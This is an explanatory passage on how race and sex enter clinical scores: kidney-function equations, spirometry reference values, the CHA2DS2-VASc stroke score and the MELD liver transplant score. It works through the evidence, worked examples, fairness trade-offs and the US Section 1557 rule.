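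Measuring glomerular filtration rate (GFR) directly takes hours, so clinics usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, so a high level in the blood suggests poor filtration. But the level also depends on how much muscle a person has and how much meat they eat. This makes creatinine a misleading measure of filtration in women with liver disease.

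The equation that most American laboratories came to use dates from 2009. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, it is

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if he is Black.

According to *Kidney function estimation equations*, a 2025 review, researchers developed the equation from data on 8,254 people, most of whom had had their GFR measured directly from urine. At the same age, sex and creatinine level, Black participants had a measured GFR about 16% higher on average than other participants, and the multiplier reproduced that difference. Researchers often attributed the difference to muscle, but the equation did not include a measure of it.

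Inker and colleagues (2021), in *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR without race*, refitted the equation without race, using development data in which 31.5% of participants were Black. For the same man, the new equation is

estimated GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

### An estimate of 18 and the transplant list

In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR is 20 or below. Consider a 59-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5 mg/dL.

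| Equation | Estimated GFR if he is Black | Estimated GFR if he is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| 2021 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

If he is Black, the 2009 equation multiplies his estimate by 1.159, which raises it from 18.0 to 20.9. That is above the cutoff of 20, so he doesn't qualify. He would qualify only when his estimate before the multiplier had fallen to 17.3 (20/1.159). If that estimate fell by 2 points a year, he would start accumulating waiting time about 16 months later than a non-Black man with the same blood results.

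The 2021 equation puts him below the threshold whatever his race. It also raises the estimate for a non-Black man of his age, who therefore qualifies later, when the old equation would have given about 18.7 rather than 20.

Only a comparison with measured GFR can show which equation is right. If the multiplier is accurate, the Black man's kidneys filter more than the other man's, and his later start on the list reflects better kidney function.

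### Four equations compared with measured filtration

Inker and colleagues made this comparison in 4,050 people from 12 other studies, 14.3% of them Black. The table shows the median difference between estimated and measured GFR. A plus sign means the equation overestimates kidney function. The last two columns show how many estimates were within 30% of the measured value.

| Equation | Median error, Black | Median error, non-Black | Within 30%, Black | Within 30%, non-Black |
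|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85% | 90% |
| 2009, without multiplier | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86% | 90% |
| 2021, creatinine | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87% | 87% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 | 91% | 91% |

The multiplier corrected for a real difference but was too large. In these data, a multiplier of about 1.1 would have brought the median error for Black participants close to zero.

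Refitting the equation without race left about the same difference in errors between Black and non-Black people as removing the race multiplier from the 2009 equation. The groups' median errors are 7.5 points apart in the refitted 2021 creatinine equation and 7.6 points apart in the 2009 equation without the multiplier. Both equations give the same estimate to any two people with the same creatinine, age and sex, so neither can remove the difference between the groups. The refitted equation underestimates GFR in one group and overestimates it in the other by almost the same amount.

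For Black patients, the 2021 creatinine equation has about as large a median error as the 2009 equation, but in the opposite direction. The old error tended to delay diagnosis and transplant listing, while the new one tends to make them earlier. For non-Black patients, the 2021 equation is less accurate than the 2009 one.

A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology nevertheless recommended that all American laboratories adopt the 2021 creatinine equation immediately. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force considered six criteria, including the consequences for care and how patient-centred each approach was, as well as agreement with measured GFR. Accepting a small loss of accuracy for non-Black patients can be reasonable if one thinks that delayed treatment for Black patients, or using race at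 all, does more harm.

All these errors are medians across people with good and poor kidney function, so they don't show the typical error near a GFR of 20. Individual errors can also be much larger than the difference between the groups. If an estimate of 20 is within 30% of the true value, the true GFR could be from about 15 to 29. About one estimate in eight from the 2021 creatinine equation is off by more than 30%. For a patient close to a threshold, a second kind of test may matter more than how the equation handles race.

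### Cystatin C as a replacement for race

Cystatin C is a protein that most cells produce and the kidneys remove. Its level in the blood depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does, although obesity, inflammation and steroid drugs can raise it. Adding it to the 2021 equation reduces the difference in median error between the groups to 3.0 points and improves accuracy in both, so measuring cystatin C works better than adjusting for race.

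Results from a second study, by Hsu and colleagues, were less favorable to removing race from creatinine equations. Leaving race out led to more underestimation of GFR and lower accuracy in Black participants, according to HealthDay's *Studies Evaluate Accuracy of eGFR Equations That Omit Race*. With cystatin C, estimates in Black participants were accurate without race.

*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, contrasts Hsu and colleagues' finding with that of Inker and colleagues, whose refitted equation assigned patients to the correct stage of kidney disease about as often as the old one. The results are compatible because an equation can keep its overall accuracy while its errors shift between groups. Hsu and colleagues emphasised the errors in Black participants.

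Hsu and colleagues also tried to find out what race was a proxy for. Accounting for influences on creatinine other than kidney function did not remove the difference between Black and other participants, which counts against the simple explanation that Black people have more muscle. Replacing race with genetic ancestry gave similar estimates. The cause could be genetic, but people with more African ancestry may also differ in diet, income or exposure to racism, so the result doesn't establish a genetic cause.

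### Disputes outside the United States

Most European laboratories have taken a different approach. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports the 2009 equation, but without separate values for Black people. The federation cites the smaller share of Black people in European countries as a reason and recommends wider use of cystatin C.

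In Inker and colleagues' comparison of four equations, the 2009 equation without its multiplier tied with the original version for the smallest median error in non-Black people but had the largest in Black people. If the same is true in Europe, the federation's choice keeps estimates accurate for the majority but makes them less accurate for a minority. But the relationship between creatinine and GFR may not be the same in Black Europeans as in Black Americans, because their ancestry and diets differ.

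The category "non-Black" combines very different populations, and removing race from an equation fitted mostly to White and Black people doesn't make it suitable for everyone else. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* (2024) cites preliminary evidence that the 2009 equation substantially overestimated GFR in Indians. The 2021 creatinine equation generally gives non-Black people even higher estimates, so it would probably make this error worse.

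### Diagnosis and drug doses

Inker and colleagues also projected how the new equations would change the number of American adults diagnosed with chronic kidney disease. The 2021 creatinine equation raised the estimate for Black adults, while the estimate for non-Black adults stayed about the same or fell. The equation with cystatin C did not raise the estimate for Black adults. That equation is the more accurate of the two, so some of the extra diagnoses under the creatinine equation may be in Black adults whose true GFR is above 60.

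An early diagnosis can lead to useful treatment, so a mistaken one may do little harm. Errors in drug doses are harder to justify this way, because underestimating kidney function can be as harmful as overestimating it. The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so an overestimate may lead a doctor to prescribe a toxic dose, while an underestimate may leave the patient with too little of the drug or none.

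For example, doctors should not give metformin, a common diabetes drug, to patients with a GFR below 30. A 59-year-old Black man on metformin whose estimate falls from 32.5 under the 2009 equation to about 29.8 under the 2021 equation would have to stop taking it. A White man of the same age whose estimate rises from 29 to about 31 could stay on it, though doctors are advised not to start the drug in anyone with a GFR below 45. Both changes are more likely to be mistakes because of the new equation's average bias, though either man's measured GFR might support the change.

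Chemotherapy leaves less room for error in estimating kidney function, and the evidence is weaker. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* (2026) notes that the studies behind the estimating equations typically did not include people with cancer. Many people with cancer have lost muscle, which lowers creatinine and makes their kidneys look healthier than they are. The review also describes a newer European equation based on creatinine, whose development data included no Black patients. A version based on cystatin C was developed with data that included Black patients, and its developers found it more accurate than other commonly used equations.

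Doctors use kidney equations for polar decisions such as transplant listing, where patients benefit from a particular result, and for non-polar decisions such as drug dosing, where they benefit from an accurate one. A hospital could use the creatinine equation for routine screening and require cystatin C or a measured GFR before a decision with serious consequences.

### Restoring lost waiting time

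From July 2022, American transplant centres had to use race-neutral estimates of kidney function. In January 2023, the national transplant network went further, announcing that Black candidates could have their waiting time backdated to when a race-neutral estimate would have qualified them.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) reports that one hospital had identified 274 eligible Black patients by April 2024.

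| Outcome | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 | 39.8% |
| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 | 38.1% |
| Already had a transplant | 26 | 9.5% |
| Removed from the list | 26 | 9.5% |
| Had died | 9 | 3.3% |

The 109 patients gained an average of 2.7 years of waiting-time credit and a median of 1.7 years, ranging from one month to 21 years. These are large gains in a system that prioritizes people who have waited longer. The median is close to the 16-month delay in the example above, although the delay depends on how fast a patient's kidneys decline.

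Every patient still on the list who had the necessary records gained time, so missing records were the only obstacle. Patients who gained nothing were also more likely to have recent results only from after they had started dialysis, which can't show when their own kidney function first fell below the threshold. This is probably because some of them had little care before their kidneys failed. If so, the policy did least for the people the health system had served worst, and a centre could help them only by searching other clinics' records.

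The study doesn't report how many patients received a transplant sooner because of the extra time, or estimate the effect on other candidates. Backdating waiting time doesn't increase the number of kidneys, so some other patients will wait longer. Supporters of the policy can reply that it corrects an earlier unfair delay, as long as the old estimates were too high. Inker and colleagues' results suggest that they were on average, but also that the new estimates tend to be too low, so some candidates may have gained more time than their true kidney function would justify.

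### What counts as normal lung function

In spirometry, a patient breathes in fully and blows into a tube as hard as possible. The device measures the total volume of air and the volume in the first second. A doctor then compares each volume with a reference value, the average for healthy people of the same age, sex and height.

Until recently, the reference value usually depended on race too. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) traces this practice to 19th-century attempts to prove that Black people were inferior. The modern reason was that average lung function differs between racial groups. Black people have 12% to 15% lower lung function on average than White people of the same age, sex and height, according to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025). The Global Lung Function Initiative,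 an international research network, therefore published separate equations in 2012 for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people.

In 2022, the network published a race-neutral equation called GLI Global, and the American Thoracic Society recommended it in April 2023. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that the equation is a weighted average of the earlier race-specific equations. It is race-neutral in that the doctor doesn't choose an equation by the patient's race.

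Suppose the reference value for air exhaled in the first second is 4.0 litres for a White man and 3.44 litres for a Black man of the same age and height, while the race-neutral equation gives 3.7 litres for both. The table shows two men's results as a percentage of the reference value.

| Patient | Race-specific | Race-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Black man who blows 2.9 litres | 84% | 78% |
| White man who blows 3.1 litres | 78% | 84% |

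If a clinic treats anything below 80% as abnormal, the race-specific equations classify only the White man's result as abnormal, although he blows more air, while the race-neutral equation classifies only the Black man's as abnormal. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (2026) cites numerous studies that found the same pattern in real data, with GLI Global leading to more abnormal results in Black patients and fewer in White patients.

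Many laboratories use the lower limit of normal, the value that only 5% of healthy people fall below, instead of a fixed percentage. With race-specific equations, the test should flag 5% of healthy people in each group, so false positive rates are equal by design. With the race-neutral equation, it flags more than 5% of healthy Black people and fewer than 5% of healthy White people.

This argument for race-specific equations depends on the reference sample being healthy. Researchers choose people without known lung disease or a history of smoking, but polluted air, poor nutrition or childhood infections may still have reduced their lung capacity. A race-specific equation treats this damage as normal if it explains the lower average in Black people, but if the cause is harmless, such as a shorter trunk for the same height, a race-neutral equation will give healthy people abnormal results.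 *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* describes both genetic ancestry and environment as relevant, and nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

Race-specific equations for lung function create what Jones and colleagues call an annotation disparity, because two people of different races with the same measurement can receive different labels. Whether the disparity passes their test for a fair pathway depends on why lung function differs between racial groups, which is unknown.

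### Testing reference values against symptoms and deaths

Since no instrument measures whether lung function is normal, researchers compare reference equations by how well they predict symptoms, disease and death. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations* reports growing evidence that GLI Global predicts breathlessness, walking distance, quality of life and mortality at least as well as race-specific equations do. *Lung Function Trajectory* cites evidence that low lung function has similar implications for mortality in different racial groups, and that adjusting for race doesn't improve predictions of clinical events.

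The largest comparison, *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024), found almost no difference in how well the two sets of equations ranked people by their risk of symptoms, new disease, hospital use and death. It used data on 369,077 people from four American and British sources. The C statistic, a measure of ranking similar to the AUC, differed by about one percentage point at most.

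The choice of equation can still matter, because changing it can move many people across a threshold while leaving their ranking almost the same, as with the race term in the advanced breast cancer model.

Mortality is also an imperfect test of lung health. Black people have a higher overall death rate than otherwise similar White people, as in Landy and colleagues' lung cancer screening model. An equation that gives Black people lower lung scores may seem to predict deaths better, even if the extra deaths are unrelated to lung health. Breathlessness and deaths from lung disease are better tests, though patients may describe breathlessness differently and access to care affects deaths from lung disease.

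CT scans offer more direct evidence because they can show emphysema, which destroys the lungs' air sacs, independently of spirometry. *Lung Function Trajectory* cites research suggesting that race-specific equations can lead doctors to miss emphysema in Black patients and underestimate the severity of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which includes emphysema. This suggests that the old definition of normal included some diseased lungs, though it doesn't show that every newly abnormal result in a Black patient reflects disease.

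Changing the spirometry equations also leaves other lung tests inconsistent with spirometry. Doctors often measure total lung capacity and how well gases pass into the blood. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations* notes that researchers developed the reference equations for both tests in White populations. A doctor may now compare a Black patient's spirometry with a multiracial average and that patient's lung capacity with a White average.

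### Surgery, jobs and disability payments

Diao and colleagues projected the effects of switching to GLI Global for 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79. The numbers below include people whose classification would become either more or less severe.

| Classification | People whose classification could change |
|---|---|
| Impaired breathing | 12.5 million |
| Medical impairment rating | 8.2 million |
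| Eligibility for certain jobs | 2.3 million |
| Severity of COPD | 2.1 million |
| Military disability compensation | 413,000 |

The changes differ by race. Impairment without blocked airways, a pattern that can indicate small or stiff lungs, would increase by 141% among Black people and decrease by 69% among White people. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans.

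A lower lung function score can qualify a Black veteran for compensation that was unavailable under the old equations. It can also disqualify a Black applicant from physically demanding work, such as firefighting, because some employers require a minimum lung function. White people's scores change in the opposite direction, so they can lose compensation but qualify for these jobs.

In lung cancer surgery, a more severe classification is not always safer. Surgeons use lung function to judge whether a patient could manage after losing part of a lung. If switching to a race-neutral equation lowers a Black patient's score from 84% to 78%, with no change in the patient's lungs, a surgeon may remove less tissue or advise against an operation that offers the best chance of a cure. *Lung Function Trajectory* cites evidence that race-specific equations predict complications after surgery no better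 than race-neutral ones. But that evidence doesn't show that surgical thresholds set for race-specific scores are right for race-neutral ones.

Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) similarly argue in *Author Reply* that, for all reference equations, specialists need to reconsider decisions based on thresholds and make sure that guidelines rest on valid data. Rules for surgery, employment and compensation need a review like the one statin thresholds received when PREVENT was adopted, ideally using the outcomes of the people those rules affect.

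To see whether a patient's lungs are getting worse, a doctor can compare the volume in litres with the patient's own earlier results, allowing for age, instead of with a reference value. A first test has no earlier results to compare with, so the doctor still needs a reference value.

Specialists seem to favour the race-neutral approach, though the evidence is limited. In *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (2026), 64% of respondents preferred race-neutral equations and 9% preferred race-specific ones, but judging by the percentages, only about 66 people answered. Respondents were about as favourable to a possible new equation that would include additional factors. Such an equation might do for lung testing what cystatin C did for kidney testing, if researchers can find measurements that explain the racial difference without treating the effects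 of deprivation as normal.

### The Section 1557 rule

American law doesn't forbid clinical tools from using race as an input, but it requires health providers to try to reduce the risk of discrimination. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this to tools that support clinical decisions, from paper flowcharts to AI. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these attributes and to reduce the risk that their use leads to discrimination. The official explanation in the Federal Register (2024) bans no input and requires no particular remedy, though it gives switching to the race-free kidney equation as an example. It calls race "highly suspect" and considers age more likely to have a sound clinical purpose,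 but doesn't rank sex against either. Providers had to comply by May 2025, when the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described the government's enforcement plans as unclear. A court struck down the wider rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions, including 92.210, remain in force. In July 2026, HHS, the federal health department, stopped treating unequal effects alone as discrimination under Title VI, a separate civil rights law covering race, colour and national origin. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that this change is limited to Title VI, so it does not repeal the duties in 92.210.

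## Sex in stroke and liver transplant scores

In 2023, the American transplant network added a term for female sex to the score that ranks patients waiting for a liver. In 2024, the European Society of Cardiology did the opposite, dropping the point for female sex from the widely used score that guides stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation. Other scores still use sex, so neither change follows a general rule. PREVENT, for example, has separate equations for women and men.

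### The CHA2DS2-VASc score

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can cause blood clots in the heart. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants prevent strokes by reducing clotting, but they can cause serious bleeding, so doctors first estimate the patient's stroke risk. They have usually used CHA2DS2-VASc, a score that adds up points for risk factors.

| Risk factor | Points |
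|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Vascular disease | 1 |
| Previous stroke or mini-stroke | 2 |
| Age 65–74 | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 2 |
| Female sex | 1 |

The 2024 European guideline uses CHA2DS2-VA, which is CHA2DS2-VASc without the point for sex. Dan and Martinez-Rubio write in *The 2024 European Society of Cardiology Atrial Fibrillation Guidelines* that the guideline rules out anticoagulants only for patients who score 0 and favours them at a score of 1. Patients who score 2 or more count as high-risk.

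Earlier guidelines added a point for women but largely cancelled it by setting a higher threshold for them. *Assessment of Blood Endothelial Cell Biomarkers in Women and Men* gives the usual cut-offs for high risk as 3 points for women and 2 for men. A 60-year-old woman with high blood pressure had 2 points and a man of the same age and health had 1, so each was one point short of the threshold for their sex. Under CHA2DS2-VA, both have 1 point and are still one point short. Teppo, Lip and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification*, therefore conclude that the sex point had little effect on treatment and served mainly as a reminder that women with other risk factors were at higher risk.

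### Sex as a risk modifier

Cardiologists included sex in the stroke score because older studies found more strokes in women. Teppo and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 17 studies in which women with atrial fibrillation had a 31% higher risk of stroke than men. Danish researchers later found that women with at least one other risk factor had a higher risk than comparable men, but that women with no other risk factors had about the same risk as men with none. Cardiologists therefore call sex a risk modifier rather than a risk factor.

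A simple points score gives every woman the same extra point, so it cannot represent this pattern. A healthy 60-year-old woman gets as many points as a 60-year-old man with heart failure, although their risks are not equal, as a cardiologist told The Hospitalist.

Finnish data fit the Danish finding. In 2007–2008, men with no risk factors had 0.4 strokes per 100 patient-years. The combined rate for men and women with no risk factors other than sex was 0.3, which implies that the women's rate was no higher than the men's, though both figures are imprecise.

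But this argument applies to very few women. In 2017–2018, only about 3% of Finnish women with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation had no other risk factor, mainly because most patients are over 65. If being female still raised the risk of the other 97%, the score would be more accurate with the point than without it. The stronger reason to drop the point is that the difference in stroke risk between women and men seems to have disappeared.

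### Changes over time

Teppo and colleagues followed 144,879 Finnish patients for up to a year after diagnosis, or until they started anticoagulants. In the early years women had more strokes than men, but by 2017–2018 there was little or no difference.

The researchers measured how well each score sorted patients into groups with yearly stroke risks below 1%, between 1% and 2%, and above 2%. Their index is the net share of stroke patients whom CHA2DS2-VA moves to a higher group plus the net share of other patients whom it moves to a lower one. The index was −0.118 in 2007–2008, which favours keeping the sex point, and +0.070 in 2017–2018, which favours dropping it.

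The index's weights for strokes and unnecessary treatments don't reflect how harmful each is, so net benefit is a better guide. The two scores had almost identical net benefit throughout, though CHA2DS2-VA did slightly better at thresholds below 2% in the last four years.

Rising anticoagulant use weakens the comparison over time. Follow-up ended because patients started the drugs in 20% of cases in 2007–2008 and 68% in 2017–2018. The later stroke rates therefore come from a smaller and possibly unusual group of untreated patients. Teppo and colleagues expect this to have little effect, partly because Finnish women and men were about equally likely to get the drugs.

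British results seem to differ. *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* found similar AUCs for CHA2DS2-VASc and CHA2DS2-VA, between 62% and 71% depending on the year, but in later years CHA2DS2-VA classified patients 6% to 15% less effectively. These data end in 2016, however, and in Finland the sex point stopped improving classification on a similar index only in 2017–2018.

Another British study, *Gender and contemporary risk of adverse events in atrial fibrillation*, reported an AUC of 65.1% for the score without sex and 63.9% for the score with it. The outcome combined strokes and other clots with deaths from any cause. Teppo and colleagues cite a registry in which women with atrial fibrillation had more strokes than men but a lower risk of death, so an extra point for women could worsen predictions of the combined outcome even if it improved predictions of stroke. For stroke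 alone, the British study found no difference between the scores. It excluded patients aged 75 or over and those with a previous stroke, as the calculator site MDCalc points out.

In 2025, *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA* reported a similar result from an international registry. The AUC for strokes and other clots was 63.7% when the score left out sex and 63.2% when it included sex, a difference that chance could explain.

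### Objections to dropping the point

In the same registry, however, women were less likely to receive anticoagulants than men with the same other risk factors. If doctors already undertreat women, removing a reminder of their risk could make this worse, even if the reminder is slightly inaccurate.

*Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke* (2025) studied 161 people with atrial fibrillation who had had a stroke. Eleven of the 81 women (13.6%) and one of the 80 men (1.3%) had a CHA₂DS₂-VA score of 1 or less. A threshold of 2 therefore had a sensitivity of 86% in women and 99% in men, which violates equal opportunity.

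This does not show that the new score is worse for women than the old one, because each of those 11 women would have had at most 2 points on CHA2DS2-VASc, also below the women's threshold of 3. A study of stroke patients cannot show how many women with 1 point never have a stroke, so it cannot show whether treating all women with 1 point would do more good than harm.

If doctors had been using a threshold of 2 for both sexes, removing the point for female sex would put some women below the threshold for anticoagulation. Few women in an elderly population would be affected. *Stroke Risk Stratification in Incident Atrial Fibrillation* (2025) covers 3,370 patients with an average age of 80, and only 3.2% of the women had a CHA2DS2-VA score below 2.

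### How MELD ranks patients for a liver

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days on the transplant waiting list. Scores range from 6 to 40, and patients with higher scores get higher priority, although blood type, distance from the donor hospital and waiting time also matter. From 2016, American hospitals used a version called MELD-Na, which had four inputs: bilirubin (a pigment that a failing liver does not clear), INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots), sodium and creatinine.

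MELD uses creatinine because kidney failure often accompanies severe liver disease and makes death more likely. But muscle produces creatinine, and women have less muscle on average. A woman can therefore have the same kidney function as a man but a lower creatinine level, and so a lower priority. *Improving Liver Allocation* (Cafarella, 2022) cites research that found this lowered women's MELD scores by 1 to 2.4 points.

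Women did worse under MELD-Na even though it did not use sex. Healio's *MELD 3.0 corrects disparity in access to liver transplant for women* (2022) reports that women were 8.6% more likely than men to die on the waiting list and 14.4% less likely to receive a liver from a deceased donor. It attributes this mainly to creatinine, but also to height, since small patients need small livers, and to the extra priority given to patients with liver cancer, most of whom were men. According to *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*, women's shortfall in transplants grew from 9% before MELD to 14% after its introduction.

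### One patient under both versions

MELD 3.0 adds albumin, a protein made by the liver, and 1.33 points for women. It also changes the weights of the other inputs and lowers the maximum creatinine value from 4.0 to 3.0 mg/dL. If b, i and c are the natural logarithms of bilirubin, INR and creatinine, the formula is

MELD 3.0 = 6 + 4.56b + 9.09i + 11.14c + (0.82 − 0.24b) × (137 − sodium) + (1.85 − 1.83c) × (3.5 − albumin), plus 1.33 for women, where b, i and c are the natural logarithms of bilirubin, INR and creatinine.

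RxToDose's *MELD Score Calculator* gives the older formula in two steps:

MELD = 6.43 + 3.78b + 11.2i + 9.57c

MELD-Na = MELD + 1.32 (137 − sodium) − 0.033 × MELD × (137 − sodium).

For example, a woman with bilirubin of 4.0, INR of 1.8, sodium of 132, albumin of 2.8 and creatinine of 1.2 has a MELD of 20.0 and a MELD-Na of 20.0 + 6.6 − 3.3 = 23.3. Her MELD 3.0 score is 23.2 before the addition for sex and 24.5 after it. The table compares her with two men who have the same bilirubin, INR, sodium and albumin. One has the same kidney function but more muscle, so his creatinine is 1.4. Rounded scores are in brackets.

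| Patient | Creatinine | MELD-Na | MELD 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1.2 | 23.3 (23) | 24.5 (25) |
| Man with the same kidney function | 1.4 | 24.5 (25) | 24.7 (25) |
| Man with the same creatinine | 1.2 | 23.3 (23) | 23.2 (23) |

Under MELD-Na, the woman scores two points lower than the man with the same kidney function. MELD 3.0 gives them the same score, and it scores her higher than the man with the same creatinine, whose kidneys probably work better than hers.

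A fixed addition is a sensible correction because MELD uses the logarithm of creatinine. If a woman's creatinine is too low by a given percentage, this lowers her score by the same number of points whether her kidneys are slightly or severely impaired. With normal albumin, adding 1.33 points has the same effect as raising creatinine by about 13%.

Women get the extra 1.33 points even when their creatinine does not lower their score relative to men's. Both versions treat any creatinine level below 1.0 as 1.0, so a woman at 0.7 and a man at 0.9 get the same creatinine points. The developers estimated the 1.33 points from deaths on the waiting list, not from measurements of kidney function, so the points may also reflect other reasons why women die more often.

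### Predicted and observed effects

Before adoption, the developers tested MELD 3.0 on past patients. It ranked them by risk of death only slightly better than MELD-Na (C-statistic 86.9% against 86.2%). But among patients who died, it moved a net 14.9% of women and 4.1% of men into a higher score group. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that a simulation predicted about 20 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. A separate simulation for the transplant network predicted equal transplant rates for women and men but no clear change in overall deaths.

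Researchers have compared outcomes before and after the change on 13 July 2023, using different measures. *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (Plasencia, 2025) gives rates per 100 person-years on the waiting list. *MELD 3.0* (UPMC, 2025) gives 90-day chances of transplant and survival. *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women* (Hep) gives the share of new patients who died or became too sick for surgery within 90 days. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) estimates survival over 180 days.

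| Outcome | Women, before → after | Men, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants per 100 person-years | 78.7 → 112.0 | 92.4 → 108.9 |
| Transplant within 90 days | 46.0% → 50.6% | 51.7% → 53.8% |
| Died or became too sick, per 100 person-years | 19.5 → 20.6 | 16.9 → 17.2 |
| Died or became too sick within 90 days | 14.4% → 9.1% | 9.9% → 7.7% |
| Survival at 90 days | 91.5% → 92.1% | 93.6% → 93.2% |
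| Survival at 180 days | 92.9% → 92.3% | 93.9% → 92.8% |

Women's access to transplants clearly improved. Better preservation of donated livers also increased the supply for both sexes, but transplants rose by 27% for women and only 6% for men.

The evidence on deaths is more mixed. In AASLD's *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women*, Allison Kwong, who helped develop MELD 3.0, says waiting-list deaths are now the same for both sexes, but 9.1% of women and 7.7% of men in that study still died or became too sick for a transplant within 90 days.

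The share of women on the waiting list during the year who died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 8.8% to 7.7%. The share of men fell from 7.4% to 6.9%, so the gap narrowed from 1.4 to 0.8 percentage points. The number of women with these outcomes fell from 712 to 667, although more women were on the list. Plasencia's death rates seem to show no improvement because they divide deaths by time spent waiting, which faster transplants shorten.

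Di Napoli and colleagues conclude that MELD 3.0 did not narrow the survival gap between women and men. In their estimates, the gap shrank from 0.95 to 0.51 percentage points, but the estimates are uncertain enough that it may not have changed. Their main figure, a 16% higher risk of death for women, is an average over the periods before and after MELD 3.0, so it cannot show whether the gap changed. They also say each period lasted 443 days, but by the dates they give, the periods lasted 324 and 417 days.

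Women's gain in transplants may not last. *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0* (Tanaka, Shane and Lai, 2025) followed 60,159 candidates until September 2024. Women's odds of a transplant, relative to men's, improved by 36% when the new score was introduced, but the improvement shrank over time. Differences in height accounted for the remaining gap. In Plasencia's data, candidates 150 cm or shorter still had 89 transplants per 100 person-years after the change, compared with 118 for candidates 176 cm or taller.

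### The fairness criteria in each score

Dropping the sex point from the stroke score brings the shares of women and men above a common threshold closer to the equality that demographic parity requires. It made calibration worse when women had more strokes than men with the same other risk factors, because a CHA2DS2-VA score of 2 then meant a higher risk for a woman than for a man. Now the score seems to mean about the same risk for both, so the sex point would overstate women's risk. Restoring the point and using one threshold for everyone would find more of the women who will have a stroke, but it would do so by treating some women whose risk is lower than that of some untreated men, as the unequal thresholds do in the diabetes example.

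The sex term brings the liver score closer to all three criteria. A given MELD-Na score meant a higher risk of death for a woman than for a man, so adding the term improves calibration. It also raises the priority of more women who would otherwise die, which serves the aim of equal opportunity, and it has made transplant rates nearly equal between the sexes. The criteria still conflict mathematically, but MELD-Na was so far from satisfying any of them that correcting one error helped with all three.

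Equal transplant rates are not a sufficient goal, however, because women may need transplants at a higher rate than men if they are still more likely to die on the list. Livers are also scarce, so giving more of them to women leaves fewer for other patients. Paulus and Kent call this kind of decision polar. A more accurate stroke score need not take treatment away from anyone who would benefit, because anticoagulants are not scarce.

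### Could a better measurement replace sex?

The case for the sex term in MELD is that it corrects a known error in another input, creatinine. Women have less muscle on average, so creatinine makes their kidney function look better than it is, and this error will persist as long as MELD uses creatinine. The point for sex in the stroke score instead reflected a difference in outcomes that has since faded. The race multiplier in the old kidney equation was also justified by differences in muscle, but these did not fully explain the racial gap in creatinine.

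Sex is still a proxy for muscle, and some commenters on the proposal objected that muscular women would gain points while men with little muscle would not. The transplant network made two exceptions that follow the biology more closely. Patients aged 12 to 17 get the 1.33 points whatever their sex, because the network found no difference in death rates or body size between boys and girls on the list. For transgender adults, hospitals can consider hormone treatment when they record sex for the score.

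The network considered several replacements. It rejected direct measurement of muscle because hospitals have no standard, widely available test. It rejected height because height mainly affected the chance of getting a transplant, while sex was more closely linked to the risk of death, which MELD is meant to predict. This leaves short patients at a disadvantage, which the network plans to address by matching donors and recipients better by size.

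Replacing creatinine with estimated kidney function might not remove sex from the calculation, because the common equations for estimating kidney function use sex to interpret creatinine. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* presents GEMA-Na as another alternative to MELD-Na.

Cystatin C, which improved the kidney equations, is the most promising replacement for creatinine, but the network found that too few hospitals could measure it. Researchers could refit MELD with cystatin C and see how much of the 1.33-point sex term remained. If the term fell to zero, the score would no longer need it, but any remainder must reflect something other than muscle that raises women's risk.

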